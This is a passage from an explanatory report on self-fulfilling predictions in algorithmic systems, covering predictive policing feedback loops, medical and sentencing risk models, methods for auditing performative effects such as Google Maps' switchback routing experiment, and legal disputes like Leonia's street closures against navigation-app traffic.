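Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they do not depend on where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports do not remove the loop, but the improvement can be large. If the reports reflected true crime rates and counted as much as police discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula would give the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. In the example with 10 and 5 incidents, such reports would gradually restore an even split. The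 danger is therefore greatest for offences that residents seldom report, and in places where some communities report less than others.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that gives less weight to incidents officers found because the software sent them. If the software sends officers to a district 90% of the time, it should ignore 90% of the incidents they discover there. In the example, the first district gets two thirds of the patrols and keeps one third of its discoveries, while the second gets one third and keeps two thirds. Both now add records at the same rate. After 100 more from each, the totals are 110 and 105, so the patrols are almost evenly split. An operator can filter the data this way without changing the software. When the researchers simulated this with PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio but remained noisy.

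The correction adjusts only for how often officers visit. It assumes that a patrol finds crime at the true rate in every district, which is false if officers stop more people per hour in one of them. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is also skewed and that their solution may fail as a result. Their model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevented enough crime, sending officers to a district because of a high forecast would make that forecast wrong.

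Evidence from working police forces is harder to interpret. In its 2025 report *Automated Racism*, Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 UK forces that had used predictive tools, 32 of them to assess places and 11 to assess individuals. One tool influenced patrols in part of the London borough of Lambeth from September 2020. Between December 2020 and October 2021, police in Lambeth stopped and searched people they recorded as Black more than four times as often as white people. But the national ratio was similar in the year to March 2023, when Amnesty reports 24.5 searches per 1,000 Black people and 5.9 per 1,000 white people. The Lambeth figure is therefore evidence of unequal policing, but it cannot show how much the tool added.

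Amnesty wants a ban on crime-prediction technology, while the UK government is expanding its use. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* describes a £4 million crime-prediction map of England and Wales, due by 2030. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the security think tank RUSI, covers a new national centre for AI in policing. The centre opened in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report. It also describes a pilot in Sarasota, Florida, that began in February 2026 and uses crime forecasts to help place patrols. Andy Marsh, who runs the UK's College of Policing, has promised rigorous evaluation before new tools spread. If evaluators checked hotspot forecasts only against recorded crime, they would approve the random software in the 100 districts.

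### Predictions that guide treatment

Doctors also use predictions to decide who receives treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy in end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It predicts each patient's chance of surviving six months from how fast the tumour is growing, and continues treating only those with a good chance. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it was helping and still treats those who gain nothing from it.

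In an invented example, the hospital has 100 patients, 50 with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 30 patients with slow-growing tumours and 20 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. After the change, 30 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive but only 10 with fast-growing tumours do, so the total falls from 50 to 40.

Hospitals often assess a model by its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The ranking looks better because patients with low scores now do even worse.

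Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature. If the treatment never hurts and goes to those with the best predicted outcomes, the AUC cannot fall. The new policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, so good results in a validation study don't guarantee that using it will help patients. In the paper's simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

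A change in AUC can still be informative to someone who knows whom the hospital treated before. In this setting, the same change can mean opposite things:

| Who receives treatment under the model | Policy before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
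| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Checking calibration can reveal harm that staff will miss if they check only the ranking. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% now do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A harmful model that was calibrated at first must therefore lose its calibration, so a self-fulfilling prediction can still produce an error signal.

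Beneficial models lose their calibration too, and retraining, the usual response to a drifting model, can remove the evidence of harm. If the hospital retrains its model on the new data, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% will survive. Doctors will go on withholding the treatment. The model will then be performatively stable and perfectly calibrated, yet ten more patients in every hundred will die within six months than before the hospital adopted it.

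Fybish and Susnjak describe models that hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of death. If a high estimate leads doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, the patient's death appears to confirm the estimate. The decision may be right for a patient whom treatment could not have saved, but the hospital never finds out which patients those were.

Some models predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital after going home. A high score leads to extra follow-up care, and if that care works, the prediction looks wrong. Suppose 40 of every 100 high-risk patients would return without the extra care, and 20 return with it. An analyst would conclude that the model doubles the real risk. Scrapping it would send 20 more of every 100 back to hospital. Retraining could do the same, because the new model would rate these patients as lower-risk and they might lose their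 follow-up care.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise guidance from US and European medicines regulators for concentrating on predictive performance after deployment. They acknowledge that their results cover a simplified case. Real hospitals already treat some patients and not others, and the models hospitals use have many features, so staff cannot apply the table above directly.

### Risk scores that raise the risk

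Judges in many US courts see software-generated risk scores before sentencing. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) argue that a high score can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend. The score may lead a judge to choose prison over probation, or to pass a longer sentence. Prison may then damage family ties, make it harder to find work and housing, and expose the defendant to other offenders. In their fictional case, an 18-year-old with no criminal record gets five years in prison for a drug offence because of a high score. He joins a gang there for protection, and after his release he kills a man for the gang. A standard accuracy check would count the score as a correct prediction, even though it helped bring about the killing.

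Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite the case of Eric Loomis to show that risk scores affect sentences. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. The judge listed his score from COMPAS, a widely used risk tool, among the reasons for refusing probation. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the court answered that it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should have asked whether a different score would have changed the sentence. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores as one factor among many.

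Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also cite studies that found more reoffending among people who went to prison than among similar defendants who did not. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a self-fulfilling score plausible, but the paper does not identify a real case or estimate the size of the effect. The average effect could be modest. For example, if a high score raised the chance of prison by 20 percentage points, and prison raised the chance of reoffending by 10 points, the score would add 2 points to the reoffending rate. A validation study would still count the extra crimes as evidence that the score is accurate.

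Past sentencing can cause a similar error before anyone uses the software. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that judges have been especially likely to imprison people with blue hair. If prison increases reoffending, blue hair will predict reoffending even though it has no other connection with crime. Software trained on records of these cases would give blue-haired defendants higher scores, and judges who relied on it would send more of them to prison. This risk extends to real scores. An older one that strongly influenced COMPAS did not account for the effect of the sentence, as its developers acknowledged.

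Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers to predict risk separately for each sentence a judge could impose. If the predicted risk is much higher after prison than after probation, the judge can see that part of it comes from the sentence. For a committed member of a violent extremist group, the two predictions might be the same. Such predictions would need evidence on comparable people who received different sentences, which is hard to find because judges choose sentences partly by how dangerous a defendant seems. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not call for ending risk scores, since a judge's private hunch can be self-fulfilling too and is harder to examine.

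### Comparing outcomes

A system should be judged by comparing outcomes with what would have happened without it. For the radiotherapy model, the relevant figures are 40 survivors with the model and 50 without it, regardless of the AUC. A hospital cannot observe both figures for the same patients, so it has to estimate one of them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts the model is less reliable, because other policies may change at the same time.

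The system also must not be able to change the measured outcome just by altering how people record it. A survey of crime victims meets this condition better than a count of incidents that patrols discover. "Without the system" means whatever the operator would have done instead. Lum and Isaac note that before police departments had forecasting software, their analysts often planned patrols from the same biased records. A fair evaluation would compare the software's patrols with the ones those analysts would have ordered.

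## How can an auditor measure what the system does to its surroundings?

To compare a control system with the alternative, an auditor first needs to know what the system did. This requires records of the predictions as the operator issued them, the actions that followed, the objective in force at the time and every later change to it. Operators need outcomes such as travel times for retraining, so they have less reason to keep forecasts they have already replaced than to keep those outcomes.

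Suppose a navigation app forecasts a 25-minute trip at 8:00, sends some drivers along other routes, and revises the forecast to 18 minutes at 8:15. If the company stores only the latest forecast, an auditor will find a forecast of 18 minutes and a trip that took 18 minutes, but no record of the 25-minute forecast that led the app to reroute drivers.

Record-keeping details also affect what an auditor can measure. MovieLens, a film-recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, records when a user enters a rating, not when she watched the film. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that this limits how well the site can detect the effects of its recommendations. A user might rate a film the day after MovieLens recommends it but have watched it years earlier.

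An outside auditor can't measure a system's effects without knowing that the system exists. New York's state comptroller reported in April 2025 that state agencies lacked inventories and audits of AI. With an inventory, an auditor can find out whom to ask, but still has to get the records from the agency or its supplier.

### Reward Reports

The most detailed proposal for such records is the Reward Report, the document in which designers keep track of what a system optimises and why. Gilbert and colleagues divide it into six parts and illustrate it with an invented deployment of Project Flow, a real research testbed for controlling traffic with self-driving cars. In the example, California's transport department (Caltrans) runs software that recommends lanes and acceleration to self-driving cars near a freeway exit in Oakland. The aim is to smooth out stop-and-go traffic for everyone.

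| Part of the report | What it records | The freeway example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the objective is in force, whom to contact | Caltrans runs it on trial from January 2021 |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures it optimises, other measures to watch, known failures | It optimises speed and safe gaps; officials also watch traffic volume and congestion |
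| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects, whether it explains itself, how people can contest it | Oakland and Berkeley can challenge its performance every six weeks |
| Implementation | How the reward, measurements, algorithm and retraining work, and their limits | Retraining takes place at least every six weeks |
| Evaluation | How the designers tested it, and how far the tests apply to real use | Tests use a traffic simulator; the benchmark is average traffic before the system |
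| Maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an early review, a log of changes | Officials meet every six weeks; a collision or near miss prompts a review |

The report also gives the exact formula for the reward, the score that the software tries to maximise:

r(t) = 25 − |25 − v(t)| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ(t), 0)

Here v(t) is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, 25 is the target speed, and hᵢ(t) is the gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two of the cars follow only half a second behind another vehicle, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1, or 19.9. Slowing the traffic by one more metre per second would reduce the reward by ten times as much as both cars' tailgating does. The formula has no term for traffic on nearby streets. An auditor can see this omission and the small penalty for tailgating in the formula,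 but not in a stated goal of "smoother traffic".

The changelog records how the system develops. In February 2021, traffic flows less well than the simulator predicted. The engineers conclude that the simulated stretch of freeway was too short and lengthen it from 500 to 800 metres. In April, Caltrans reports that the software is holding back diesel vehicles near the exit. Officials start tracking those vehicles separately but change nothing else, because accidents and complaints have not increased. In May, the new figures show significantly less diesel traffic at the exit. By June, residents near neighbouring Emeryville are complaining about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials look back through the log, connect the complaints with the earlier entries and set up a taskforce.

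The log helps officials find the cause, but ten weeks pass between the first warning and the taskforce. None of the listed measures covers the streets of Emeryville, and the formal right to contest the system belongs to Oakland and Berkeley. The section on known failures also dates the diesel problem to the February version, while the changelog dates it to April. Even this short, invented report contradicts itself, so an auditor should check a real one against the raw logs.

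Gilbert and colleagues say in their earlier white paper that third parties should be able to audit design choices and contest them in court. That requires operators to write Reward Reports candidly, because outsiders can draft one but can't supply facts that only the operator has. The examples in the 2022 paper are demonstrations by its own researchers, although they consulted Meta's designers for one about the chatbot BlenderBot 3. Their report on MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, leaves several fields blank and describes the flow of data as poorly documented.

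### What operating data cannot show

Even complete records may not show what a system caused. On road A from the earlier example, each extra minute in the forecast shortens the actual trip by 0.8 minutes. Suppose rain adds 5 minutes to the trip, and the operator always forecasts 15 minutes on dry days and 20 on wet days. The actual trip then takes 21 minutes on dry days and 22 on wet days.

Two explanations fit these figures exactly. Rain may add one minute while drivers ignore the forecast, or it may add five minutes, with the higher forecast removing four by sending drivers elsewhere. Another year of the same records would not help an analyst choose between them, because rain and the higher forecast always occur together. The explanations differ in what would happen if the operator published a forecast of 20 minutes on a dry day, which it has never done. The trip would still take 21 minutes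 if drivers ignore forecasts, but 17 if they respond.

Statisticians say an effect is identified if enough data of the available kind would reveal its size. The effect of this forecast is not identified. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method called Predicting from Predictions, which uses a model's own prediction as an additional input when estimating the outcome. It works only if the effect is identified. Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang proposed the method in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) and found three conditions that can make the effect identifiable.

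The most dependable method is randomisation. Suppose the operator tossed a coin each dry day to decide whether to publish a forecast of 15 or 20 minutes. Trips would take 21 minutes after the 15-minute forecast and 17 after the 20-minute one. Because the coin chose the forecast, only the forecast could explain the difference.

An analyst can also identify the effect of the forecasts if the model in use is overparameterised, meaning here that its predictions vary in a more complicated way than the direct effect of its inputs. Suppose each millimetre of rain adds 5 minutes to a trip. An erratic model's published forecasts are 15 minutes for a dry day, 20 for one millimetre of rain and 15 for two, and the actual trips take 21, 22 and 31 minutes. If the analyst knows that the effect of rain is linear, she can compare the two days with the same forecast to find that each millimetre adds 5 minutes.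 With that forecast, the trip in one millimetre of rain would have taken 26 minutes. It took 22, so the higher forecast shortened it by 4 minutes. This reasoning fails if the effect of rain is not linear, and she cannot tell from these three trips whether it is.

The remaining condition is that the system produces only a few distinct outputs. Suppose a map turns a road red when the expected trip exceeds 20 minutes. Conditions are almost the same at 19.9 and 20.1 minutes, but drivers see different colours. A sudden drop in traffic at the threshold is therefore probably due to the colour, provided nothing else changes there. The result is most reliable for conditions close to the threshold.

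All of these methods require the operator to have recorded its predictions. If none of the conditions holds, somebody has to create a comparison. Fybish and Susnjak describe hold-out sets, in which an operator shields part of the population from the model's influence and observes what happens to them. In medicine this may mean withholding a useful prediction from patients, which is hard to justify. Another method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, tests whether a change in the data came from the model or from outside, but it requires the operator to misclassify some cases deliberately. Researchers can avoid interfering by relying on observed behaviour, but they may then attribute changes to the system that had another cause.

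### Why Google switched whole cities

A further problem in traffic is that one driver's route affects other people's trips. A test that randomly assigns each trip to the new or old version of a routing algorithm and compares the average times can therefore make a good new algorithm look bad.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 drivers take road A, which takes them 19 minutes, and the other 300 take a road that always takes 20. A new algorithm moves one in seven of the drivers on road A to the other road. If everyone gets the new algorithm, 100 drivers move, road A speeds up to 17 minutes, and the average trip falls from 19.3 minutes to 18.2. Now suppose that a random half of the drivers get it. Only 50 move, and road A takes 18 minutes:

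| Algorithm | Drivers on road A (18 minutes) | Drivers on the other road (20 minutes) | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 300 | 200 | 18.8 minutes |
| Old | 350 | 150 | 18.6 minutes |

The new algorithm appears to make trips 0.2 minutes longer, but giving it to everyone would make them 1.1 minutes shorter. Drivers with the old algorithm benefit from the emptier road without taking any of the detours. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* acknowledges a related problem in its simulations. Cars that follow an app's advice share the roads with cars that don't, so comparing the two groups probably understates the app's effect.

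In its six-month experiment, Google avoided this by switching each whole city between the two algorithms from day to day, which is called a switchback experiment. On treatment days, the altered algorithm applied to every trip that would have crossed a targeted road segment. Arora and Kreidieh explain that it favoured alternatives with similar travel times and road types. Comparing days can capture effects on all traffic, including drivers who don't use any app.

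The paper appeared in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026) reports that the alternative routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones. Speeds on the targeted highways rose by about 2% across the ten cities, with the largest gain, about 4.6%, in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Google Maps moved some drivers from Highway 101 to Interstate 280, which saved those who stayed on 101 about 30 seconds or more.

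Diverting a few cars can have a noticeable effect because delays grow steeply as a road fills up. A standard traffic-engineering formula multiplies the travel time on an empty road by

1 + 0.15 × (V/C)⁴

where V is the volume of traffic and C is the road's capacity. Under this formula, removing 2% of the cars shortens the trip by 0.07% on a half-full road, by 1% on a road at capacity and by 1.8% on a road 20% above capacity. This is a reason to target congested segments and move their traffic to roads with room to spare.

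### How far to trust the result

RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the experiment, reports an average saving of 0.25% of trip time, with normal day-to-day variation 40 times as large. On a 30-minute commute, that is a saving of 4.5 seconds against a variation of 3 minutes. No driver would notice the saving, and a few days of data from one city would not reveal it. Google needed months of alternating days in several cities to separate the effect from weather, accidents and chance.

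It also used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects for all cities and hours together. When the data for one city are noisy, the model also uses data from the others, which makes the estimates steadier but pulls unusual results towards the average. A city where the new routing did harm could therefore look more like the other nine than it really was, so an auditor should ask for each city's unadjusted figures as well.

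A switchback also assumes that one day's routing doesn't affect the next day's traffic. If a fifth of the diverted drivers repeated the detour out of habit on the following ordinary day, the comparison would show only about four fifths of the effect, because the ordinary days would include some of it too. An operator can check for this by running each version for several days in a row and seeing whether the difference grows.

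Slow responses to a permanent change are harder to detect. Faster roads attract more driving, which engineers call induced demand. According to unwire.hk, Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the researchers, said that the team kept its changes marginal to avoid attracting many more drivers. The test could not establish whether more drivers would have come, because drivers didn't know which mornings would be faster and so had little reason to change their habits. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the approach could save thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year, but that saving depends on the gains lasting once drivers have adjusted.

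Google's account covers speeds, travel times, fuel use and estimated emissions, but gives no results for noise, crashes or air quality outside people's homes. According to unwire.hk, San Francisco traffic engineer Ricardo Olea warned that navigation apps sometimes send drivers through residential streets unsuitable for through traffic. Google's preference for similar types of road may have prevented much of this during the experiment, but only traffic counts for individual streets could confirm it. In 2026, California's legislature approved a study whose subjects include effects on local roads.

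Google was also evaluating its own system. Researchers from Berkeley and Stanford took part, but RedState reports that every author works or has worked for Google Research. The paper was peer reviewed, and Google released the statistical code. Google kept the trip data confidential, so outsiders can examine the method but cannot repeat the calculation. Google also would not tell the news site SFGATE whether local authorities knew about the experiment, according to iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien*.

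Many road agencies have their own sensors that count cars and measure speeds on major roads, so an independent check would not require anyone's trip data. If Google gave these agencies the list of targeted segments and the dates of the treatment days, they could compare their readings on those days with readings on ordinary days. They could also place temporary counters and noise meters on the streets most likely to receive diverted cars. Before a future test, the operator could give an auditor the dates and the measures of success, so that it could not choose the most flattering ones afterwards.

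### Simulating a city with and without the app

The experiment measured the effect of a small change to an app that many people already used, not the app's overall effect on a city. Measuring the overall effect would require comparing the same city with and without the app. Researchers can do this in a simulation by varying the share of drivers who follow the app's advice from none to all.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* does this for the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. The researchers derived trips from GPS data and requested routes from six services run by Google, Bing, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised adoption in steps of ten percentage points and ran each simulation ten times. Cars without an app took roughly the fastest route, with small random errors to represent drivers' imperfect knowledge. The results for heavy traffic differed by city:

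| City | Drop in the number of road segments used, at full adoption | Carbon dioxide emissions as adoption rises |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption, after which the benefit shrinks |
| Milan | 4–7% | Google and TomTom: 19–22% lower at full adoption. Bing and Mapbox: about 12% lower at 60–70% adoption, after which the benefit shrinks |
| Rome | 10–14% | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service; four of the six later exceed the level without an app, by up to 9% |

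Navigation apps helped most when they moved cars onto roads with spare capacity. In Florence they sent more traffic to a main road that had been only moderately busy, and the benefit levelled off as that road filled. In Rome they sent cars to a few major roads that were already crowded. Even TomTom's eco-routing service, which accounts for fuel use, followed a similar pattern; a route that saves fuel for one car may waste it when thousands take it.

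The simulated traffic shifted mostly towards highways and other main roads. In Florence, these roads' share of emissions rose from 18% with no adoption to 36% with full adoption. This seems to conflict with complaints that apps send cars down quiet streets. One possible reason is that the researchers requested routes based on typical rather than live traffic, which left out the accidents and sudden jams that can make a side street look attractive.

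Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City was more favourable. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that users saved an average of 6.5% in travel time and 1.7% in carbon dioxide emissions. Those whose route the app changed saved 12.5% and 3.4%, which implies that about half the users got a different route. These figures cover only the app's users, not everyone on the road, and reflect traffic conditions during the pandemic.

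Arora and colleagues expected the savings to grow as congestion returned. The Italian results make that less certain, because in heavy traffic the benefit depended on how many other drivers were following the same advice. A city can't settle the question by picking a simulation, because each one depends on assumptions about what drivers would do without an app. If the simulated drivers know the roads better than real drivers do, the app will look less useful than it is.

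Experiments can help test those assumptions. A simulator of Los Angeles, for example, should reproduce what happened when Google diverted a small share of trips there. If it can't, its predictions for full adoption deserve little confidence. This test would rule out some bad models, but passing it would not prove a model's predictions right, since congestion may behave differently when most drivers change routes.

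### Performative power

An overseer may also want to know how much an operator could change, whatever it has done so far. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this in *Performative Power* (2022):

P = max over f in F of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. For each person u, z(u) is what she does now and z_f(u) is what she would do after change f. The function dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance. Performative power is the average difference in behaviour under the change in F that has the largest effect.

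For road A, an auditor could set dist to 1 for a driver who changes roads and 0 for one who doesn't. With the accurate forecast of 18.3 minutes, 667 of the 1,000 drivers take road A. If the operator may raise or lower the forecast by up to one minute, it can move 40 drivers, so its performative power is 0.04. If it may publish any number, a forecast of 35 minutes would empty the road, so its power is 0.67. A rule that limits what the operator may publish can thus reduce its power even if drivers trust it as much as before.

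Because the measure is a maximum, testing one change gives only a lower bound. Google deliberately altered under 2% of trips, and its app has more than two billion monthly users, according to unwire.hk. The experiment shows the effect of a cautious change, but Google could probably move far more traffic.

Outsiders can imitate a change to Google's algorithm for volunteers, even though they can't alter the algorithm itself. Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt did this for online search in *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results and recorded which ones people clicked. A similar tool for navigation could change the order of the suggested routes and record which one each volunteer drove. This would measure how strongly the order influences drivers, but not its effect on congestion, because a few hundred volunteers are too few to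 change a city's traffic.

To study congestion, an outside auditor could compare independent traffic counts before and after an event that affected all users at once, such as an outage or a major update. This would be weaker evidence than a planned experiment, because an outage might coincide with a storm or a holiday, and drivers may behave differently during a brief failure than they would if the app had never existed. The auditor would also need to know exactly when the change happened, which for an update may mean asking the operator.

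A firm can have high performative power without having done harm. Fybish and Susnjak note that firms can use this power to steer people towards more profitable outcomes. But a firm could also use it to keep traffic away from a flooded road. The measure is most useful before anything has gone wrong, for deciding which operators need close supervision.

### Choosing which systems to audit

Few auditors could run a six-month experiment on every system they oversee. Fybish and Susnjak offer a simpler first step, the Performative Strength vs. Impact Matrix, which they designed to help practitioners judge how serious performativity is and what to do about it. Strength is how far a model changes the data that its operator later uses to train or evaluate it. Impact is how large and severe the consequences of that change are, for better or worse. They give an example for each combination:

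| Strength | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Earthquake aftershock forecasts | Shops' stock forecasts | A one-time trick to exploit a market |
| Medium | Music recommendations | Online shopping recommendations | Risk scores for bail |
| High | Computer-controlled game characters | Surge pricing for rides | Credit scores |

Fybish and Susnjak recommend that people rather than automated retraining govern every system in the high-impact column. They consider automated methods acceptable for low-impact systems of medium or high strength, and they consider ordinary monitoring sufficient for low-strength systems with low or medium impact. But their written descriptions leave out shopping recommendations and surge pricing. A navigation app would probably be grouped with one of these, so the matrix gives little guidance on how to govern it.

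The ratings are also subjective, as Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge, and practitioners still need diagnostic tools to place a system, they say. The first rating of strength can only be a guess, because strength is what an audit has to measure. Fybish and Susnjak rate bail scores as medium in strength because a judge makes the final decision. That is reasonable if judges often depart from the score, but the rating should be higher if they nearly always follow it.

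The definition of impact can also mislead an overseer, because it counts only consequences that arise from the model changing the thing it predicts. By this standard, a hurricane forecast has negligible impact even if it saves thousands of lives, since it doesn't alter the storm. That definition suits someone deciding whether the weather data are still reliable, but an official responsible for the highways would want to know that the forecast can send half a city onto them.

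The matrix is still an easy way to sort a long inventory, as long as nobody treats a guess as a measurement. An auditor who doesn't know how strongly a system affects its surroundings should rate it high until the operator produces records or experimental results that justify a lower rating.

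## Who controls where navigation apps send traffic?

The company that runs a navigation app decides what the app optimises, which is mainly how quickly each user arrives. An audit may show that the app is filling a side street with cars, but usually neither the auditor nor the town that maintains the street has the power to change the routing. Residents of the street get the noise, the danger and the worn-out road surface.

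Road authorities and navigation apps have different goals. *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*, a 2023 article by the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, cites the sociologist Antoine Courmont, who says public planners manage traffic across a whole area, while apps treat a jam as a problem for each driver. Camille Combe, who co-wrote a report on congestion, told AlgorithmWatch that Waze, an app owned by Google, doesn't distinguish a street leading to a school or hospital from any other urban street.

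Drivers can also point out that the roads are public and that people took shortcuts long before navigation apps existed. Courmont says that the apps do "nothing illegal". The dispute is over who may decide when too many drivers are using a legal shortcut.

### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge to New York City, and drivers had cut through the borough for decades. By January 2018, its police chief, Tom Rowe, was blaming navigation apps for thousands of extra cars a day, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). He had 18 officers, and the mayor told BTPM (2018), a public broadcaster, that Leonia had received no help from the agency in charge of the bridge, the state or the county.

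That month the borough closed its streets to outsiders during rush hours unless they had business in town. The ban covered some 60 residential streets (Brasuell, 2018, *Road Closures and Lawsuits*). Residents hung yellow tags in their cars. Offenders faced a $200 penalty or up to 15 days in jail.

Within weeks, local businesses were complaining that the signs drove customers away, and WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) describes the borough's plan to replace them. But *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) reports that the closures calmed traffic. The borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance, and CBS News reported that Waze and other apps were showing the streets as off-limits to non-locals. If the police fined nobody, the signs and the apps' maps probably caused most of the effect.

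Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia on her way home to Edgewater, sued at the end of January. She argued that the borough was violating the public's freedom to travel, and told a local newspaper that it was pushing traffic into neighbouring towns. "If every town did what Leonia did, it would be absolutely ridiculous," she said. The state's Department of Transportation joined the case in June and won it in August.

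In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (2018), Judge Bariso refused to reconsider the ruling against Leonia's street closures. In New Jersey, a local traffic rule that has any impact on a state road needs the approval of the state's transportation commissioner. A regulation defines "impact" to include any rule that applies at an intersection with a state highway or within 500 feet of one. Leonia had closed every street on the eastern side of Grand Avenue, a state road, so drivers could no longer turn off it there. The whole scheme was void because the borough had no approval. Bariso declined to uphold the closures on streets farther away, because too few would remain to serve the borough's purpose. He added that no state law gives towns the power to create "no through" streets.

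The ruling required Leonia to take down its signs and tell the app companies that the streets were open. The court thus corrected the apps' maps by ordering the town to act, although the companies were not parties to the case.

Leonia also asked Bariso to suspend the ruling while it sought approval for new ordinances. He weighed the harm on each side and decided that residents would only have to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier, while the many drivers who pass through each day would suffer more from the closures. His comparison left out noise and danger to pedestrians, partly because Leonia's request did not claim those harms. He therefore measured the residents' losses in travel time, much as a navigation app would.

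Leonia then submitted new ordinances, which the commissioner rejected in October 2020. The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court upheld her decision in April 2022 (*In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*). Leonia had relied on a 1998 traffic report and had not supplied the engineer's certificate required by law. The commissioner also found that the closures would create more traffic problems and hazards. The court's opinion binds only the parties, but the department's long-standing objection to "no through" streets applies across the state.

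The commissioner also rejected Leonia's account of the cause. She accepted that rush-hour traffic there was complicated, but concluded from the department's counts that drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge were not responsible. Her conclusion contradicts Rowe's account, and the opinion doesn't include the counts or explain the method behind it. Counting cars at an intersection doesn't by itself show where they came from or whether an app sent them. The app companies hold trip records that could help settle such a dispute, but the opinion mentions no evidence from them.

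### A diversion plan that the apps ignored

*You Can Get There From Here*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, describes a plan for diverted traffic that western Connecticut's regional council drew up in 2011 with the state's emergency managers. When a crash blocks Interstate 84 or US Route 7, the plan keeps diverted traffic on state roads. The state transport department follows the same policy for accidents and major roadworks, and the diversion maps are online.

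The apps nevertheless sent drivers down Hall Lane in Newtown, a country road so narrow that two small cars may not be able to pass each other. On a normal day it carries 125 to 150 vehicles. After a crash on the interstate, the apps would send 600 drivers there, including some in buses and in trucks pulling 50-foot trailers. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck and needed towing, which caused more delay.

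Newtown studied the problem for about a year and then made Hall Lane one-way. Its police chief, David Kullgren, said the change had helped and had not harmed small streets nearby so far. The town had to change the road because it could not make the apps follow an existing plan.

A route that looks fast can also endanger the app's own user. During wildfires in the Los Angeles area in 2017, some apps detected empty roads and sent drivers towards the fire. An authority that closes a road for safety needs a reliable way to get the closure into the app within minutes.

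### What a road authority can do

The tools below run from those that affect only the road to those that bind the company.

| Tool | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical changes and turn bans | The speed or layout of the street | Residents and emergency vehicles face them too |
| Closures to through traffic | Who may use the street | The town may lack the legal power or the police |
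| Data sharing | What the authority and the company know | The company can still propose the same route |
| Duties on the app | What the app must display or take into account | Vague duties are hard to enforce |
| Direct limits on routing | Which streets the app may propose | Traffic may move to streets that are not on the list |

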